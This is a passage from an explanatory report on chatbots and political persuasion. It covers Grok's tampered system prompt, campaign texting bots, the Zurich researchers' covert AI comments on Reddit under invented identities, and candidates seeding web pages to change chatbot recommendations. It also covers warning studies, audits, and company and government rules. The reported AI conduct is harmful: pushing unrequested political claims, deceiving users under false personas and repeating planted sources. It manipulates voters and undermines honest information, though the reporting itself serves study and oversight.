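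Regression to the mean could also explain why the apparent polarization was about four times as large among people who seldom posted. Wang and colleagues suggest that these people relied more on ChatGPT, but a label based on only a few comments is also more likely to be wrong, so regression to the mean would be strongest in this group. The researchers also report that infrequent posters wrote longer comments after ChatGPT's release, which they see as a sign of AI use. This increase, too, appears only in comparison with the year before. The average length of these comments hardly changed within the ChatGPT year.

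Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates, partly to rule out an effect of the midterm election on 8 November 2022, and found no similar shift. These checks don't rule out regression to the mean, because moving the date also changes how the periods line up with the months used for labelling. Labelling people by comments from well before the first period compared would be a simple remedy.

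The evidence for the fall in hostility is stronger, since the fall happened in the ChatGPT year, but ChatGPT may not have caused it. The decline was larger among frequent posters, who showed fewer signs of using ChatGPT than infrequent posters did. An election campaign had also just ended, which could explain why the forum was calmer.

Even a reliable change in the comments wouldn't show that ChatGPT had changed anyone's views. People can post comments that are more partisan than they are, and the scoring method counts vocabulary, so a comment that repeats an opponent's phrases to reject them may appear to share the opponent's slant. The researchers also couldn't directly tell who had used ChatGPT. A chatbot company could run a better test by randomly assigning consenting users to either its usual assistant or one that states both sides of political questions. It could then survey both groups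 over several months about their views and their understanding of opponents.

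## Cases of one-sided political use and the safeguards tried

The company that makes a chatbot, an operator that builds a service on it, an outsider who changes the web pages it reads, and the user can each make its political answers one-sided. There are recent cases of each, but none includes a good measurement of how many people changed their views.

### A hidden instruction at xAI

On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about other things. When one user asked it to confirm the salary of the baseball player Max Scherzer, Grok replied with claims about attacks on white farmers and a controversial anti-apartheid song, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. These replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted.

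xAI's explanation was that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorization at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its usual review (Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025)). It did not disclose what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out. Musk had previously accused South African leaders of pushing for a genocide of white people, but that is not evidence that he ordered the change.

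Nobody measured whether the replies changed anyone's opinion. The instruction was easy to notice because it produced political answers to questions about baseball. The assistant in the eight-week experiment on stealth persuasion brought up its subject only when a conversation already touched on it, and a company that wanted to influence users would probably have its chatbot do the same.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, review changes more strictly and have staff monitor the chatbot around the clock, according to SpaceDaily. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a new instruction, but it doesn't reveal changes made through training. In July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called this an "idiotic response", and the next day he released a new version that named low fertility rates instead. Brookings' *Is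 the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* cites a newspaper analysis in which Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved to the right between the May and July versions. Brookings thinks that further training is the most likely cause.

### Campaigns that text voters

An operator can make a chatbot favor one side without help from the company that trained the model. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. The texts offered a "virtual assistant" that would answer questions about the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. The group said more than 10,000 people replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026).

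Taylor won easily, but there was no comparison group to show whether the texts helped. A rough calculation suggests that the conversations had little to do with it. If they raised the share voting for Taylor by 10 percentage points among those who replied, about as large as the effects in the Canadian and Polish experiments, they would have gained her

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 votes,

or about one for every 1,100 people texted. The real number could be lower, because some people who replied may have supported her already. The texts may also have reminded people to vote without starting a conversation.

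Other companies report similarly low numbers. In *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026), Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said his firm had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. He said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. By those figures, 0.5% to 2% of the people contacted have a conversation as long as those in persuasion experiments. The campaign can still benefit from shorter exchanges by learning what voters care about and using that in later messages.

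The Wisconsin assistant came from Convos, a company that bases its chatbots on a candidate's website, past remarks and talking points, according to Deseret News (2026). BallotBot's developers restricted their chatbot to California's official voter guide, and using only vetted material may reduce errors. But one side supplies the material for a Convos chatbot, so a voter who asks about the opponent's record gets that side's account.

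Campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell recipients in their first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks that using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical and that a disclaimer would help but defeat the purpose of personal outreach. A Convos co-founder disagrees. He says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent* that some people talk longer when they know they are texting with an AI, though he has a commercial interest in this and calls the evidence anecdotal. Disclosure probably doesn't make the arguments much less persuasive, since conversations about conspiracy theories worked even when people thought they were talking with a human expert.

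### AI comments under false identities

The Wisconsin texts identified the sender as a virtual assistant and made clear which candidate it favoured. Researchers at the University of Zurich disclosed neither the AI nor the experiment when they tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Their bots posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. Some bots posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025.

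Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that has changed their view. The AI comments earned 137 deltas, or one for every 13 comments. According to a draft of the findings reported by iAfrica, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human comments on this measure.

This is weak evidence of how persuasive the AI was. A delta doesn't show how far someone's view moved or whether the change lasted, and human users had no particular reason to try as hard as the paid debaters in the British experiments. The false identities also make the result hard to interpret. Readers can't check a stranger's claim to have survived sexual assault the way they can check a statistic, so the invented experiences may have persuaded people more than the arguments did. The researchers also personalized some comments. They decided not to publish their results.

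The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible. They said they had checked every comment for harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people would stop trusting that they were arguing with other people, a trust the forum depends on.

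The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and the findings too valuable to suppress. The university later said that the committee would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a reanalysis of the comments, also recommends consulting communities, because such experiments can harm a whole forum as well as the individuals in it.

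Labelling each comment would have spoiled the test, as the researchers said, but covert persuasion can be studied with consent. The consent form for the eight-week experiment, for example, mentioned that participants might encounter persuasive information.

### Changing what chatbots read

Many chatbots now search the web before responding, so people can affect their answers without access to the chatbot or its instructions. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in a Democratic primary for Missouri's state legislature, found that chatbots had only basic information about him. One recommended his opponent, Tanya Lakins, for her focus on small businesses. Lloyd then published questions and answers about himself on his website, and the chatbot recommended him instead, according to The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026).

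He was following advice from CampSight, a tool that examines how chatbots describe a candidate. It comes from Run for Something Action Fund, a progressive group. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines, who leads the team behind the tool, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over the answers. Beth Simone Noveck of Northeastern University is more doubtful because the models change often and unpredictably.

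Lloyd's experience can't settle the question, because chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. A proper test would repeat the prompt many times before and after the change and compare the results with those for candidates who changed nothing. It is also unknown how many voters saw either recommendation. There is better evidence that new information can reach a chatbot quickly. Caucus AI, a research company that tracks chatbots' political answers, found that text newly published on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

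*US political candidates tailor messages for AI models used by voters*, in The Jerusalem Post, describes a presentation obtained by Reuters that a firm called Visigent had prepared for Mike Minogue, the Republican challenger to the governor of Massachusetts. The firm proposed hundreds of policy pages written for chatbots, paid placements on websites that the models already cite, and content on Reddit and YouTube. It would track the chatbots' answers and keep changing the material until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. His campaign did not respond to Reuters, so it is unclear whether it accepted the proposal.

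When a candidate states a position on her own website, the chatbot has something accurate to report and users can recognize the source's interest. This can be valuable, since a test by the think tank Demos before Scotland's 2026 election found errors in more than a third of AI answers, including invented candidates and financial scandals. But a paid article on another site may look like independent support, and a chatbot that cites several of them could make one campaign's message look like a consensus.

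Estimates of how many voters could see such answers vary widely. Cameron Hickey of the National Conference on Citizenship said about 25% of eligible American voters had asked a chatbot about a candidate when deciding how to vote, which would be roughly 60 million people. Caucus AI estimated that at least 16 million people in total were getting election information from AI.

Users can also tilt a chatbot's answers by stating their politics. In 2024, the political consultant Matt Lusty asked ChatGPT whom he should vote for as a "MAGA Republican". It recommended a candidate on the mistaken grounds that Donald Trump had endorsed them. Lusty had asked for advice from one political perspective, so a one-sided answer was appropriate, but he still needed accurate facts about the candidates.

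### Warnings before a conversation

A warning could in principle protect users no matter who is responsible for the slant. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can make mistakes, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue.

In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Some participants in the second experiment also learned which position the chatbot was instructed to argue for, but this added detail was not clearly more effective than the general warning. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's views by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%. Because the chatbots changed views only modestly,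 the reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

The percentage is only a rough measure of how much persuasion the warnings prevented. The chatbots mostly argued against people's initial views, so the measured shift includes some movement toward the middle that would have happened anyway. For example, if people move 8 points without a warning and 4 with one, the total movement halves. But if 2 points in each group would have happened anyway, persuasion falls from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds.

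Warnings can also make people resist accurate information. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison had 2,144 Americans talk briefly with GPT-4.1 about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. The model had instructions to correct it truthfully. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing party. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

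| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the correction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 points | – |
| Training data favours the other party | 0.93 points | 23% |
| The same, with Altman's political links | 0.86 points | 28% |

Among people who had strongly believed the misconception, 34% of those who saw no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. People who saw the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they were not simply ignoring the chatbot.

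Democrats and Republicans received opposite accusations of bias about the same model, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how the two groups responded. A politician who calls a chatbot biased could therefore weaken its accurate corrections, whether or not the accusation is fair. However, the correction kept most of its effect even after the strongest attack.

A general warning may damage trust less than a partisan accusation. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in trust in AI, while DiGiuseppe and Robison's strongest message reduced it by 0.10 standard deviations. However, every chatbot in Orchinik and Rand's experiments had instructions to persuade, so they could not test whether warned users would still accept a balanced explanation or a correction. Testing that would require varying both the warning and the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. A good warning would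 reduce the influence of misleading answers much more than that of accurate ones.

The effect of warnings in everyday use is uncertain. Participants read them just before a conversation, whereas regular users may stop noticing a message that appears every time. A campaign or company trying to persuade people also has little reason to display an effective warning.

### Outside audits

Auditors can ask several chatbots the same questions and compare the answers, which can reveal problems that an individual user would miss. Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, asking each question three times. Apart from Grok, the mainstream chatbots that answered had not moved noticeably to the right since earlier tests, despite the change of government in Washington.

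The results depended on the test. Grok moved to the right on one quiz, but the other still classified it as an "establishment liberal". Gab's chatbot Arya got the most conservative position on the second quiz, although in the Washington Post's test it had made mostly left-leaning arguments. Truth Social's chatbot cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, yet its answers were left of centre, so auditing only its sources would have led to the opposite conclusion from auditing only its answers.

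A single pass rate can also hide what went wrong. Forum AI found that 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, according to Bloomberg Government. An answer with correct facts but a poor source would count as a failure, as would one that invented a scandal. Users need separate figures for each problem because they can check a weak source but may not notice a missing argument.

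Audits also go out of date. If an edited web page can change a chatbot's answer within minutes, a test conducted a month before an election is weak evidence of what voters will see on election day. Auditors also can't easily examine a campaign's private text conversations or the answers a chatbot gives someone after months of conversation. Brookings calls for a shared standard that would let outsiders test all companies' models the same way. That would make results easier to compare, but auditors would still need to repeat the tests and use realistic conversations.

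### Company rules for elections

AI companies can also restrict what campaigns do with their models, but their rules differ. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits political advertisements in ChatGPT and the use of OpenAI's products to create or distribute campaign messages on a large scale. Campaigns may use the products for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. A text service that tried to persuade thousands of voters to support a candidate would therefore break these rules if it ran on an OpenAI model.

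Anthropic bans the use of its models for deceptive campaigns, fake content meant to influence politics and misleading information about voting, but allows ordinary campaign material. It tested its models on 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

The models did less well in longer simulated conversations about influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate opinion with fake personas or fabricated content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%, but an operator can keep trying until something works. Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run such an operation without human help. With safeguards, its latest models refused almost every task. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks.

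One difficulty in enforcing such rules is that a model usually cannot verify claims in its instructions. In the Zurich experiment, the researchers' instructions falsely assured the AI that Reddit users had given informed consent. A company therefore also has to look for suspicious patterns across accounts, as OpenAI and Anthropic say they do. Neither company can control people who run an open model on their own computers, and the British experiments showed that even a small one can be persuasive.

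Company rules also do little about outsiders who change a chatbot's sources. AI company officials say their models are trained to resist manipulation, including by political actors, NOTUS reports. But Lloyd's changes to his website broke no rule and may have altered a recommendation. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were still recommending candidates the day before the 2026 midterms.

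The companies also write and enforce these rules themselves. xAI's internal policies prohibited what happened to Grok but did not prevent it. The main argument for outside oversight is that a company that decided to favour one side could change its policy as well as its model.

### Government rules

In July 2025, the White House issued an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". It does not directly regulate the chatbots that the public uses, although a company that wants government contracts might change its public models too.

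The order responds to a real pattern, since both Republicans and Democrats judged many models' answers to lean left. The objection is that its definition of bias is itself political. Brookings notes that the definition includes concepts such as systemic racism, unconscious bias and "transgenderism". Americans disagree about these ideas, so a balanced response on racial inequality would have to explain why some people think institutions discriminate and why others reject that view. If a test counted the first explanation as bias, a model would score better by leaving out one side.

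A government could reduce this problem by having people from across the political spectrum judge the answers instead of listing forbidden ideas. It would still have to choose the questions and the judges, and a company that depended on government contracts might be reluctant to challenge those choices.

In a more direct case of official pressure, Missouri's attorney general objected when chatbots ranked Trump last among recent presidents. *Reason* argues that companies have no legal duty to treat political leaders equally, and that the attorney general was the one attempting censorship. Two legal experts consulted for Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* thought the companies had a strong legal position because of *NRA v. Vullo*. In that 2024 case, the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech that the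 officials dislike. The same protection would cover many chatbot answers that users consider slanted.

European Union law focuses more on how an AI system influences people than on its political position. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It probably would not cover a chatbot that openly argued for a candidate with accurate facts, but it might cover one that did so covertly and invented evidence. A regulator would still have to show that misleading a voter was significant harm.

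The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising requires advertisements to carry a label and identify who paid for them, and restricts the use of personal data to target them online. The label could help readers recognize the kind of paid placement Visigent proposed. It would help chatbot users less if the chatbot repeated a paid article's claims without the label.
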